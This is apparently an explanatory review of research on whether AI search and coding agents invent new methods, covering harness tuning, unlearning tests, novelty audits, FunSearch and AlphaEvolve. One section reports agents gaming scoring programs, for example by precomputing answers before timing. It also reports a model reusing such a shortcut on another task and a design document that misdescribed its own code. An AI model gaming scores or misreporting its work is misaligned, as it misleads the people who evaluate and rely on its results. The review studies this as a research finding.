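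Gideoni and colleagues compared the search's contribution with that of the people who set it up on one of the mathematical problems, which was to find a function that makes a certain number as small as possible. Mathematicians had reached 0.3523 by searching over a narrow family of functions. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's code-evolution system, had lowered this to 0.3521 within the same family, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines matched it. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed a larger family of functions and rescaled the formulas to keep the calculations stable, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482. This human change to the problem lowered the number about twenty times as much as the search had within the original family.

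Prompts also affect results. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for a circle-packing problem states the best known result, suggests putting larger circles in the centre and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends a particular software package. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that mostly just stated the problem. The standard prompt made both baselines slightly worse, perhaps because its advice addressed mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Three runs are too few to measure the effect precisely, but comparisons between searches should use the same prompt for both or credit the prompt's writer with part of the difference.

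### Agent harnesses and the majority vote

Gideoni and colleagues also tested searches for agent harnesses. Each search designed a harness to help GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, answer questions from a mathematics competition for school students, with at most ten model calls per question. The searches used the 30 questions from 2024, with three attempts at each, and the researchers tested the winning harnesses on the 30 questions from 2025. They compared ShinkaEvolve, Hu and colleagues' search and 50 independently sampled harnesses with a much simpler method, a majority vote over five or ten answers.

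On the 2025 questions, the majority vote beat the winning harnesses from all three searches. Those harnesses dropped by more than ten points between the two years, while the majority vote lost only about five. The 2025 questions were probably harder, which would explain a similar loss for every method. The rest of the harnesses' drop came from selecting ones that had scored well by luck.

A rough calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 50 harnesses are equally good, and each has a 50% chance on every question. With 90 attempts, the score of a single harness typically varies by

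$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{90}} \approx 0.053$$

or 5.3 percentage points. The highest of 50 such scores will on average be about 2.25 times that far above the true value, so the winner will appear to get about 62% right. Its next test will bring it back to around 50%. Real questions vary in difficulty, and a model nearly always gets some of them right and others wrong, which makes the effect smaller, but a search can easily produce a gain of several points without improving anything.

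When Gideoni and colleagues evaluated the selected harnesses ten times instead of three, the searched harnesses' scores on the 2024 questions fell too. ShinkaEvolve's harness had a 49% chance of outscoring the best independently sampled one on a given run, so the two were indistinguishable. To test more carefully, they tried every harness briefly and gave the top ones a longer test, which costs about half as much as testing every harness at length. They also picked the harness whose runs most often beat the others', instead of the one with the highest average score. With these changes, independent sampling found a harness that did about as well as a ten-answer majority vote.

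At its best, the search matched majority voting, which people have used for years and anyone can write in a few lines. But these results cover one weak model and one kind of question, where majority voting works unusually well because every answer is a single number. For a long command-line task, there is no obvious way to vote. Feedback may also contribute more in harness searches with rich traces, since Lee and colleagues got much worse candidates when they withheld the traces.

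Search may tie with plain sampling even when the model has produced a new idea. Both methods use the same model, so if 50 independent samples contain a component that seems original, the model may have produced it without the search. The tie shows only that repeated selection wasn't responsible. Finding out whether the model invented the component or reproduced it from its training data would take a different experiment.

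### Removing an idea to see whether it returns

*Unlearning* is further training that makes a model lose specific knowledge. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposed using it to test for invention. Researchers would remove a known result from a model, then see whether the model could work it out again from permitted starting points. An automatic checker, such as a proof verifier, would decide whether the model had succeeded.

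Removing the result's name and standard statement would not be enough, so Yang wants to remove its whole *forget-closure*, which includes paraphrases, code, intermediate results and chains of reasoning that lead to the result indirectly. Researchers would also have to check for leaks and make sure a little further training or clever prompting didn't bring the knowledge back. Yang ran no experiments but suggested a few, including one on the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a text without going back over characters it has already compared.

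Taken literally, the definition removes too much. It covers every chain of reasoning that leads to the result, but the model can succeed only if its permitted starting points also lead there. This is close to Fodor's puzzle about how anyone could learn a concept they couldn't already express. In practice, people have to decide which steps the model may keep, and the outcome depends on that choice. The model has only a small gap to fill if they remove too little, but even an inventive model will fail if they remove too much.

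Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, carried out an experiment of this kind with 20 classic algorithms, including Knuth–Morris–Pratt. They used three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, or weights: Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Gemma-4-12B. They trained a separate copy of each model for each algorithm, which made 60 altered models. The procedure had three stages:

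1. They trained the model to respond to questions about the algorithm as if it didn't know it.
2. They continued with reinforcement learning, in which a second model judged each answer. An answer earned a reward only if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. General training on mathematics and code, mixed in throughout this stage, helped to preserve the model's other abilities.
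3. They gave the altered model a programming problem that the algorithm solves, with a strict time limit on the code. The model could run code and submit answers over as many as 20 rounds. After a failed submission, the altered model itself also wrote a diagnosis of what had gone wrong.

Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three hint levels. Without a hint, it had only the problem and the required efficiency. A high-level hint added the main idea, and a step-by-step hint described the whole procedure in words. The table gives the share of the 20 algorithms that a model recovered at least once.

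| Model | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint | Before unlearning, no hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 50% | 65% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 30% | 45% | 80% | 85% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 55% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

For nine of the algorithms, no model succeeded without a hint, even though one success in 128 attempts would have been enough. With a high-level hint, at least one model recovered five of those nine. The other four needed step-by-step instructions, including Strassen's method for multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers), which splits each matrix into quarters and needs seven smaller multiplications instead of the usual eight. Even without a hint, the problem statement revealed much of this method, because it specified a running time of $n^{\log_2 7}$, where 7 is the number of smaller multiplications.

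Using difficulty ratings from a programming-contest website, Zhao and colleagues found that the models recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms with the easiest problems and none of the six with harder ones. The easy one they missed was the Boyer–Moore vote, which finds an item that makes up more than half of a list. Its code is very short because it stores only one candidate and one counter, but the idea of letting unlike items cancel each other out is hard to think of, so the length of a program is a poor measure of how much invention it took.

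An earlier version, from April 2026, gave a more favourable reading because its best model recovered half of the ten algorithms tested without hints. The best model in the revised version recovered 55% of twenty, nearly the same proportion, but the emphasis is now on the algorithms the models failed to recover.

More rounds of revision made little difference to which algorithms a model could recover. When Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen3-4B-Thinking's diagnoses of its own failures with a stronger model's, the success rate per attempt rose from 30.1% to 36.6%. Without any diagnoses, it fell to 20.5%. The share of algorithms recovered was 50% in all three cases. Making more independent attempts seemed a better way to widen the range of algorithms recovered, probably because a fresh attempt can start in a different direction, while revision mostly repairs the current one. Independent sampling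 also did well in Gideoni and colleagues' tests.

### What recovery rates measure

Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as roughly an upper limit on the models' ability to invent these algorithms, because unlearning is incomplete and any leftover knowledge can only make recovery easier. The altered models showed clear signs of leftover knowledge. Between 18% and 28% of their answers to test questions about Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes through a network, still revealed something about it. One successful attempt by Qwen3-4B-Thinking reached the right method by reasoning about what would happen "if we don't use a heap". Programmers often use a heap, a type of data structure, in Dijkstra's algorithm, so the model may have been adapting a version it half remembered.

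The unlearning also covered questions about each algorithm, but Zhao and colleagues left out programming tasks like those in the test to avoid teaching the models to refuse them. But a model that can no longer explain an algorithm might still reproduce code for it from memory. Qwen3-4B-Thinking revealed nothing about Kadane's algorithm, a short method for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum, yet recovered it in 96% of attempts. It may have worked the method out again or reproduced familiar code, and the success rate can't distinguish the two.

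The upper-limit argument fails if unlearning also damages the ability to reason, because that damage would lower recovery too. After unlearning, average scores on a mathematics competition fell from 81.3% to 77.1% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 82.2% to 68.0% for Gemma-4-12B. The copies of Gemma that had unlearned the Hungarian algorithm and the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, two of the nine algorithms that no model recovered without a hint, scored only 53.3% and 45.6%. Their failures to recover those algorithms are therefore weak evidence about invention.

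The training could also block a specific line of thought. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge withheld the reward from answers that connected shortest routes with a priority queue, which always supplies the item with the smallest value next. In one failed attempt, Qwen3-4B-Thinking considered using such a queue to process points in order of distance. It then dropped the idea because "that's for Prim's algorithm", submitted a slower method, and was still submitting it ten rounds later. Someone who had never learned Dijkstra's algorithm would have no reason to reject this key step after thinking of it.

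Zhao and colleagues respond to the worry that unlearning damaged the models by pointing out that the altered models do well with step-by-step hints. This shows that the models can still write the code, but it is weaker evidence that they can still think of the method, which is what the test is supposed to measure. In a few cases unlearning seemed to help. Gemma solved the Dijkstra problem without hints in 52.3% of attempts before unlearning and 88.3% afterwards, so the training must have changed more than the model's knowledge of one algorithm. Each altered model came from a single training run, and a second run might give different figures.

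Another, gentler intervention leaves the model's weights alone and blocks the fragments of text with which it would begin an algorithm's name. This lowered the success rate by an average of 23 points across four models, including two larger ones with 27 and 31 billion parameters. The models still recovered 92.5% of the algorithms at least once, compared with 98.8% without the block. Apparently the models often find a method by first recalling its name. Some of the drop may come from the awkwardness of the restriction, since the blocked fragments for Dijkstra's algorithm included single letters such as "D" and "B". However, scores on general mathematics and programming tests fell by only about four to six points.

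All these models are far less capable than frontier models. The larger ones lost somewhat less when the researchers blocked the names, so the strongest models may not fail in the same places. Outsiders can't run the unlearning experiment on a model such as Claude Opus because they don't have its weights.

Removing an idea from a harness proposer would be harder still. To remove majority voting, for example, researchers would have to decide whether the model may still know about juries, elections and averaging repeated measurements, any of which could suggest it. The three hint levels are easier to borrow, because a judge can read the proposer's instructions and check whether they state only the task, give the main idea or spell out the procedure. By that standard, AFlow's instructions give at least a high-level hint about ensembles, so a majority vote in one of its harnesses would be the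 instruction writer's idea.

An easier control is to compare the model's training cutoff with the date an idea was published. Gideoni and colleagues note that the training data of the Gemini 2.5 models they used ends in January 2025, months before AlphaEvolve's results appeared, so the models couldn't have memorised those answers. To test harness tuning the same way, one could use an older model as the proposer and check whether it writes a component that engineers published only later. If it did, and nothing in its instructions suggested the component, there would be a good case that the component was new to the system. A failure would be harder to interpret, since it might only mean that the older model is weaker.

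## Counting new methods over many runs, and comparing with people

Even if an older model wrote a harness component before engineers published it, one such case would not show how often tuning produces new ideas. To estimate a rate, researchers have to collect many finished designs, define what counts as new, and count the designs that qualify. Three groups published audits of roughly this kind in 2026. None studied a search over harnesses alone. Their agents optimised programs, designed parts of processors and entered machine-learning competitions. The work still resembles harness tuning, because a coding agent writes a program, another program scores it, and in most runs the agent can use the score to improve its next attempt.

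### One design in 72

In *ArchEval*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 20 problems in computer architecture. They counted novel designs on the six problems where the agent writes a hardware mechanism in C++. The agents were GPT-5.5 running in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B running in a simpler harness. Each agent attempted each problem under three conditions: with repeated feedback from a simulator, with the simulator's source code but no prepared way of testing designs, and with no simulator at all. The six problems therefore produced 72 submissions (6 problems × 3 conditions × 4 agents).

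A submission counted as novel if it did more than combine up to three known policies and tune their parameters. Read literally, this definition would count a combination of four known policies as novel, so it is looser than requiring a new primitive. Only one submission met it, a cache policy by GPT-5.5.

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of data the processor is likely to need again. When the cache is full, a replacement policy determines which item to remove. The usual choice is the least recently used (LRU) item, because data the processor hasn't used for a while is less likely to be needed soon. The cache in this problem has 2,048 sets with room for 16 items each, and the policy may store only 256 bytes of its own data, which is one bit per set.

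GPT-5.5's policy ignores how recently the processor used an item. In outline, it works like this:

```python
def choose_victim(items, incoming, instruction, s):
    candidates = items[8:] if hot[s] else items
    def priority(item):
        p = scramble(item.address, incoming, instruction, s)
        if region(item.address) == region(incoming):
            p += LARGE
        return p
    return max(candidates, key=priority)
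```

The `scramble` function mixes four numbers (the stored item's address, the incoming item's address, the address of the instruction that requested it, and the set's number) into one that looks random. The policy evicts the item with the highest result. Items from the same region of memory as the incoming one get a large bonus, which makes them more likely to be evicted. The single bit per set marks some sets as "hot", and half the items in those sets are safe from eviction.

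With this policy, the processor ran at 0.91 times its speed with LRU. Wang and colleagues conclude that the one time an agent departed from known policies, it did worse than it would have by using a standard policy well. But LRU would have broken the agents' limit of one bit per set, since sixteen items can stand in about 21 trillion different orders and recording their exact order takes 45 bits. A fairer comparison is with the other three agents' designs, which had the same limit and were also made without a simulator. They reached between 0.94 and 0.97, so the novel policy was still the worst of the four, but the gap was smaller than with LRU.

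The policy's novelty is also debatable. The scrambling step is a version of random replacement, a standard policy that many real processors use. On Arthur's account of invention, a new primitive should exploit some regularity, in this case in how programs use memory. The scrambling step doesn't do this, though the two extra rules are at least an attempt to. The policy seems to belong at about step 3 of the five-step novelty scale (known components combined to do a new job).

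The judge that called it novel, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the four agents under test. Wang and colleagues say that its labels need further calibration, and they ran each agent only once per problem and condition. Two of the 72 submissions, both from Gemini 3.5 Flash, were exact copies of the starting file. In another submission, Gemma's design document described one kind of branch predictor, which guesses which way a program will go next. The code implemented a different kind, so a judge who relied on the document would have graded a design that wasn't in the code.

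The novel policy came from the condition with no simulator. With repeated feedback showing that the policy was slow, GPT-5.5 would probably have dropped it. A harness tuner that selects on score would also drop it, so an audit of final designs can miss new ideas that an agent tried and discarded.

### Three solutions in 252

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) carried out a larger audit in *Beyond Final Scores*. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, worked on 36 tasks in the Claude Code harness. The tasks included speeding up a sorting program, fine-tuning a model on visual mathematics problems and writing code for graphics processors. Each task had a time budget of 2 to 12 hours and started from a working program with a lot of room for improvement. Each model attempted each task three times, and the audit included only the best-scoring attempt, giving 252 solutions (7 × 36).

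Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the solutions into eight categories. For each one, it received the task, the code changes, the history of saved versions and the agent's own notes. The main test was whether a competent practitioner would recognise the core idea as a known technique. Li and colleagues considered false claims of novelty worse than missed ones, so they told the judge to choose an ordinary category when in doubt. They then reviewed by hand every solution the judge had called novel.

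Only three solutions (1.2%) kept the label. The largest category was solutions that combined several known techniques (111, or 44.0%). One of these sped up a text-search program with about a dozen standard optimisations, added over more than 20 rounds. Another 16 solutions (6.3%) exploited the scoring. The remaining 122 made more ordinary changes, such as tuning numbers or replacing a slow algorithm with a textbook one.

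The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0:

- GLM-5.2 built a circuit that compares two numbers without any spare bits to work in. It combined a gate that swaps two bits when a third is 1 with a way of writing logical functions using only "and" and "exclusive or".
- Kimi K2.7 Code had to predict the next frame of a video. It estimated how things were moving, shifted the previous frame accordingly and predicted only the remaining difference.
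- LongCat-2.0 had to ruin an image classifier's accuracy by changing as few bits of its weights as possible. The standard method searches through the weights for the most sensitive ones. LongCat-2.0 instead identified a small group of bits, in the layers that rescale signals, on which the whole network depends.

According to Li and colleagues, none of these is a new technical primitive. In each case, a new insight about the task led the model to use familiar components in an unusual way. That puts all three at step 3, unless one counts a new description of the problem, which would move Kimi's or LongCat's up to step 5. That would be hard to justify for Kimi's solution, since video compression has for decades treated frames as movement plus a correction.

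LongCat's solution has a different problem, because the judge's instructions contained a strong hint. Li and colleagues deliberately gave the judge no worked example of a novel solution, so that it wouldn't just look for similar ones. But the instructions do illustrate novelty with a one-line example, in which someone turns a bit-changing task into an analysis of which weight makes the network collapse. LongCat-2.0 did something very close to this.

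### Why unusual solutions often exploit the scoring

A scoring program measures a proxy for the real goal, such as the time a program takes on a fixed set of test inputs. If those inputs are predictable, a program can prepare the answers before timing starts and get an excellent score without being any better at the task. An agent's search for a high score doesn't favor a better method over a shortcut like this, and the shortcut is often easier to find.

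That is how exploits can outnumber novel methods by 16 to 3. GPT-5.5 produced half of the exploits. The ratio partly reflects the definitions, since the judge was instructed never to count an exploit as novel, however clever. The two counts were also checked unevenly, because the manual review covered only the candidates for novelty.

Exploits can pass the reuse test for a new primitive. In a separate experiment, each model wrote down lessons from one task and used them on others. Gemini 3.1 Pro recorded a shortcut as a general lesson and applied it to a different task. Its best score on that task rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the program was no faster at the actual computation. Anyone who finds an unfamiliar component in a tuned harness should therefore check how it raises the score before asking whether it is new.

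Li and colleagues also ran a small harness search. Claude Opus 4.8 studied how LongCat-2.0 behaved on three tasks and revised the instructions, rules and hooks around it over four rounds. The tuned harness tells the agent to work out what the scoring program really rewards, to try a larger change when small ones stop helping, and to restore its best version before finishing. These are sensible step 2 changes. They raised the average score by 0.12 on the three tasks and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same type, with no clear gain on unrelated ones. The advice to study the scoring could also encourage an agent to exploit it.

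One of the hooks prompts the agent to reconsider its approach every five saved versions. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. A familiar harness component can apparently lead the model to try something bolder than it otherwise would, so auditing only the harness may miss part of what tuning changed.

### Agents further from known solutions than medallists

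Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict these counts. They studied ten past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best machine-learning model for a given dataset. Their agents used GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, both older than the strongest models in the other audits. For each competition, they collected between 877 and 3,747 solutions that people had published, and measured how far the agents departed from them. They call this historical novelty, after Boden, and measure it in three steps:

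1. A language model summarises the approach in every solution, human or not, so that differences in coding style don't count.
2. An embedding model finds the human solutions whose summaries are closest to the agent's.
3. GPT-5 compares the agent's approach with these close matches and rates its novelty from 0 to 4.

They also rated medal-level solutions that people had submitted after the competitions ended. Like AIDE, AIRA-Dojo in the table is a harness for machine-learning agents.

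| Solutions | Average novelty (0 to 4) | Runs at medal level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People, bronze | 0.29 | all |
| People, silver | 0.52 | all |
| People, gold | 0.74 | all |
| Qwen3-32B in AIRA-Dojo | 0.80 | not given |
| Qwen3-32B in AIDE | 0.84 | 10.85% |
| GPT-5 in AIDE | 1.42 | 21.25% |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 | not applicable |

GPT-5's solutions were nearly twice as novel on this scale as the gold medallists', but only about one run in five would have won a medal. Among people, those who won better medals had more novel solutions. The agents mostly failed to turn novelty into better results. Bhushan and colleagues looked at 92 attempts in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for performance. In 87% of cases the agent kept refining the same approach, and the median change in performance was zero. In one run on photographs of diseased cassava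 leaves, GPT-5 reached the maximum novelty rating on its fourth attempt and then got the same accuracy six times in a row.

The bottom row of the table is a check on the measure. Bhushan and colleagues took solutions that agents had written for one competition and rated them against the human solutions to another, which used a different type of data. The average was 2.39. They argue that if the agents' novelty were aimless, their ordinary solutions would score about as high. Those solutions scored lower, which rules out complete aimlessness, but the check also means that a solution gets a higher novelty rating when it is unsuited to the task. Part of GPT-5's lead over the medallists may therefore come from approaches that people avoided for good reasons.

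The medallists could also read the final leaderboard and other people's published code, and Kaggle competitors routinely build on each other's work. Solutions developed from the same earlier work will resemble one another, so an agent that starts without it is likely to produce a different solution even if it does nothing inventive.

Three trained people rated how much each of 300 attempts differed from earlier attempts in the same run, and GPT-5's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-5's ratings of how much an attempt differs from human solutions have no such check, and that difference is harder to judge because there are thousands of human solutions.

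### Whether the three audits disagree

The two comparisons mostly measure different things. Bhushan and colleagues compare a solution with what people published for one competition, while Li and colleagues compare it with what a competent practitioner knows. A well-known technique that nobody used in a competition can therefore get a high rating in the first comparison and still count as ordinary in the second.

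For example, suppose people have published 1,000 harnesses for the invented question-answering task, and none of them translates the question into German and back to get a second wording. If a tuner produces a harness that does this, that harness is far from all 1,000. But most engineers who work with text know that translating a sentence into another language and back produces a paraphrase, so under the rules in *Beyond Final Scores* the harness uses a known technique.

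The score of 1.42 out of 4 is also an average, which can come from many slightly unusual solutions without a single breakthrough, whereas the other two audits count only solutions that pass a threshold. All the results could be explained by agents that often choose unusual arrangements of known parts, rarely go beyond those parts, and can't reliably tell which arrangements are worth keeping.

Some of GPT-5's attempts got the top rating, but nobody has given those a manual review like the one in *Beyond Final Scores*. If a good share of them passed, the 1.2% would look too low, and the results would really disagree.

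### How much three hits can establish

Small counts leave a lot of uncertainty. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ solutions is novel, the *Wilson interval* gives a range of underlying rates that fit the data:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $z = 1.96$, this is a 95% interval. The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly for rare events. For one hit in 72, its range starts at −1.3%.

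| Count | Observed share | 95% Wilson interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 252 | 1.2% | 0.4% to 3.4% |
| 1 of 72 | 1.4% | 0.2% to 7.5% |
| 0 of 252 (new primitives) | 0% | 0% to 1.5% |

The last row uses Li and colleagues' statement that none of their three novel solutions was a new primitive. Finding no new primitives is still compatible with a true rate of about one in every 70 solutions.

These intervals assume that the solutions are independent, and they aren't. The 252 solutions cover only 36 tasks, and the 72 submissions cover only six problems. If a task has an overlooked trick, several models may find it. The models also learned from much of the same text. If the 252 solutions carried only as much information as 126 independent ones, their interval would widen to 0.3% to 5.0%.

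The judge's mistakes matter at least as much. Let $\pi$ be the true share of novel solutions, $s$ the share of those that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of ordinary solutions that it wrongly calls novel. The expected number of hits is

$$n\,[\pi s + (1-\pi) f]$$

Suppose nothing is novel, so $\pi = 0$, and the judge is wrong about only 2% of ordinary solutions. In 252 solutions it will still report $252 \times 0.02 \approx 5$ hits, more than the three that survived review. In 72 submissions it will report 1.4 on average, and the chance of at least one is

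$$1 - 0.98^{72} \approx 0.77$$

Even if no agent had done anything new, a judge with an error rate of only 2% would produce roughly the single hit seen in *ArchEval*. That rate isn't a pessimistic assumption, because GPT-5 agreed only imperfectly with the human raters on an easier question.

The manual review in *Beyond Final Scores* largely protects its count from false positives. But it can't recover novel solutions that the judge classified as something else, and the instructions made that mistake more likely. If the judge identified only half of the novel solutions, the true number would be about six, or 2.4%. There may also be novel attempts among the 504 that never reached the judge because another attempt at the same task scored higher.

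### What carries over to harness tuning

The agents' habits probably carry over to harness tuning better than the rates do, because a harness proposer is usually the same kind of coding agent. Harness tuning should therefore produce mostly combinations of known components, some exploitation of the benchmark and an occasional unusual arrangement. Published harness changes from various groups fit this pattern.

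The rate could be higher or lower for harnesses. Engineers have studied processor caches since the 1960s and harnesses for only a few years, so the list of known harness components is shorter and a departure from it is more likely to be new in history. But harness scores are noisy and expensive to obtain, which makes it harder to recognise a promising but unfinished component. Neither effect can be estimated well.

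A low rate per run still allows plenty of new ideas in total. Suppose 1.2% of harness searches ended in a design as novel as the three above. The chance of at least one in 100 independent searches would be

$$1 - 0.988^{100} \approx 0.70$$

One impressive example from a laboratory that runs hundreds of searches is therefore consistent with a success rate of about 1%. The laboratory would also get false positives, because a judge that mistakes 2% of ordinary designs for new ones has an 87% chance of making at least one such mistake in 100 ordinary designs. Anyone who claims that a search produced a new method should report how many runs it took.

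*Beyond Final Scores* used about $100,000 worth of model calls in total, including experiments unrelated to novelty. Each novel solution therefore cost at most $33,000, which isn't much compared with the cost of a research team.

### How often people produce something new

A rate of 1% looks bad only if people do much better, and the best large-scale evidence on people comes from patents and scientific papers. In 2015, Hyejin Youn and colleagues analysed US patents from 1790 to 2010. The patent office labels each patent with codes for the technologies it involves. They counted each code's first appearance as a new building block, and the first appearance of a set of codes together as a new combination. About 60% of patents introduced a new combination, and that share stayed steady over time. The arrival of new codes slowed sharply, which fits the argument that most invention recombines existing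 parts.

Brian Uzzi and colleagues did something similar for science in 2013, using 17.9 million papers. They compared how often each pair of journals appeared together in papers' reference lists with how often it would if citations were shuffled. Most papers were highly conventional. The typical pair was rarer than chance in only about 3 to 4% of papers, although around 41% contained a small group of pairs that were. The papers most likely to become highly cited combined mostly very conventional pairs with a few unusual ones. About 9% of these papers reached the top 5% by citations, nearly twice the average rate.

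That result may help explain why the agents gained little from novelty. The successful papers added something unusual to a base that already worked, while GPT-5's solutions often moved away from the approaches that won medals. This is only an analogy, since citations measure attention from other scientists and a Kaggle score measures accuracy.

The 60%, 41% and 1.2% figures can't be compared directly, so they don't show that people are 30 or 50 times as inventive. The patent figure counts new combinations, which the audits mostly classify as ordinary. It also covers only inventions that passed an examination for novelty, which leaves out routine work such as writing a textbook sorting algorithm. The 252 solutions cover every task, including any that left no room for invention, and the agents were asked for a better score rather than a new idea.

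New codes are closer to new primitives, but they depend on hindsight. The patent office creates a code once enough patents need one, then applies it to older patents. The first patent under a code therefore looks like an origin partly because others followed it. When a judge grades a harness component a week after it appears, no later work has had time to follow it. The office may also split a crowded category just to make searching easier, which adds codes without any new technology. Uzzi's measure is a less direct measure of new primitives than new codes are, because a paper can introduce a completely new method while citing the usual journals.

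A direct comparison would give engineers the same 36 tasks and the same time limits, then have a judge grade all the solutions without knowing who wrote them. If the engineers wrote 252 solutions and 13 were novel, compared with the agents' three, the difference would be clear. If only six were novel, the difference could easily be chance.

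## Examining the strongest claims of new ideas

An audit of ordinary runs can easily miss a rare but important invention, so this section examines the best-known successes of automated search. Some came from searches for mathematical programs, learning rules or training methods, and the most recent came from language models working on open scientific problems. These successes can show that automation can produce something new, but none of them involved harness tuning. Whether harness tuning can do the same depends on how similar its conditions are to theirs.

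### FunSearch and the cap set problem

The cap set problem is to find the largest set of points in which no three lie on a line. Each point has $n$ coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around at the edges. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to six dimensions.

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, had a language model write programs that build such sets. Their system, FunSearch, puts two earlier programs in the model's prompt, usually high-scoring ones, and the model writes a new version. People supplied most of the program, which in outline looks like this:

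```python
def solve(n):
    chosen = []
    for point in sorted(all_points(n), key=priority, reverse=True):
        if not completes_a_line(point, chosen):
            chosen.append(point)
    return chosen
```

The search wrote only `priority`, the function that decides the order in which the program considers the points. It started from a version that gave every point the same priority. In eight dimensions it found a set of 512 points, up from the previous record of 496. Anyone can check this by computer. Two points determine the third point on their line, so there are only 130,816 pairs to go through.

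No one had found this set before. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that beating the best known result shows that the model didn't just retrieve the answer from its training data, which seems right for the set as a whole. Its structure is less new, since they note similarities to the Hill cap, a known set of 112 points in six dimensions.

Only 4 of 140 runs found the 512 points. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, cite this as part of a "reproducibility crisis" in the field. The criticism applies only to the search, since anyone can verify the 512-point set. The low success rate also makes negative results hard to interpret. A team that stopped after ten runs would have had about a 75% chance of missing the set, and might have concluded that the method couldn't beat the record.

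Researchers also applied FunSearch to the related problem of bounding the *capacity* $C$, which measures how quickly the size of the largest cap set grows as dimensions are added. Mathematicians know that $C$ is at most 2.756 and try to raise the lower bound.

| Stage | Lower bound on $C$ |
| --- | --- |
| Best result before FunSearch | 2.2180 |
| First FunSearch result | 2.2184 |
| Search restricted to symmetric sets | 2.2195 |
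| Same restriction, larger set | 2.2202 |

After the first result, the researchers read the winning program the search had produced and noticed that it treated twelve coordinates as four groups of three. Rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They recognised that this was useful and searched only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which made the search space much smaller and let them work in higher dimensions. About four fifths of the total improvement came after this step.

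### New objects and new methods

The 512 points are a new *object*. They settle one question, but nobody can apply them to a different problem. The symmetry is closer to a new *method*, because researchers can use it to decide where else to look. Showing that harness tuning produces new ideas requires an example of a new method, since a primitive has to be reusable in other designs.

FunSearch directly produced a method for bin packing, the task of placing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, deciding on each item as it arrives. A standard rule, *best fit*, puts each item in the bin with the least room that can still take it. Starting from best fit, the search found rules that use the tightest bin only if the item would nearly fill it. Otherwise they usually use a roomier bin, which avoids leaving gaps too small for any later item.

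Romera-Paredes and colleagues developed one such rule on small problems and tested it on larger ones. On the benchmark with the most items, it used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for best fit. The improvement is reusable, but the rule is best fit with an added condition, so it belongs at step 2 or 3 of the novelty scale.

FunSearch had two advantages that a harness tuner lacks. It drew about a million samples from the model, and its cap set scores had no noise, so it could detect an improvement of a single point.

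### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, can rewrite entire files of hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) applied it to more than 50 mathematical problems and report that it matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%.

AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The school method needs 64. Strassen's 1969 method, which multiplies two 2×2 matrices using seven multiplications, needs 7 × 7 = 49 when applied twice.

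AlphaEvolve evolved a program, and that program found this method by gradient descent. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that people supplied a minimal code skeleton. In one example, AlphaEvolve then made 15 successive changes to the optimiser, the starting values, the measure of error and other settings. Machine-learning engineers ordinarily adjust these parts, though Google DeepMind calls the changes "highly non-trivial".

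Others soon pointed out that 48 wasn't a record in every sense. MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* notes that a method Shmuel Winograd published in 1968 already needed only 48. It uses the identity

$$a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 = (a_1+b_2)(a_2+b_1) - a_1a_2 - b_1b_2$$

The right-hand side has three multiplications instead of two, but $a_1a_2$ depends only on a row of the first matrix and $b_1b_2$ only on a column of the second, so a program can compute each once and reuse it. The 16 entries of the answer need two multiplications each, the rows of the first matrix need eight, and the columns of the second need another eight, so the total is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. In 1970, Abraham Waksman reduced the total to 46.

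These older methods assume that $a_2b_2 = b_2a_2$, which holds for numbers but usually not for matrices. Programmers can multiply large matrices by dividing each one into a 4×4 grid of smaller matrices, then dividing those in the same way. AlphaEvolve's method works at every level of this division, but Winograd's and Waksman's don't. For matrices with about a million rows ($4^{10}$), there are ten levels, and the new method needs about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's, since $(48/49)^{10} \approx 0.81$.

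The practical gain is doubtful because the method needs many more additions. It uses 1,264, compared with 318 for Strassen's method, according to a count on MaplePrimes made before any attempt to reduce either number. Other methods that in theory scale much better to very large matrices already existed.

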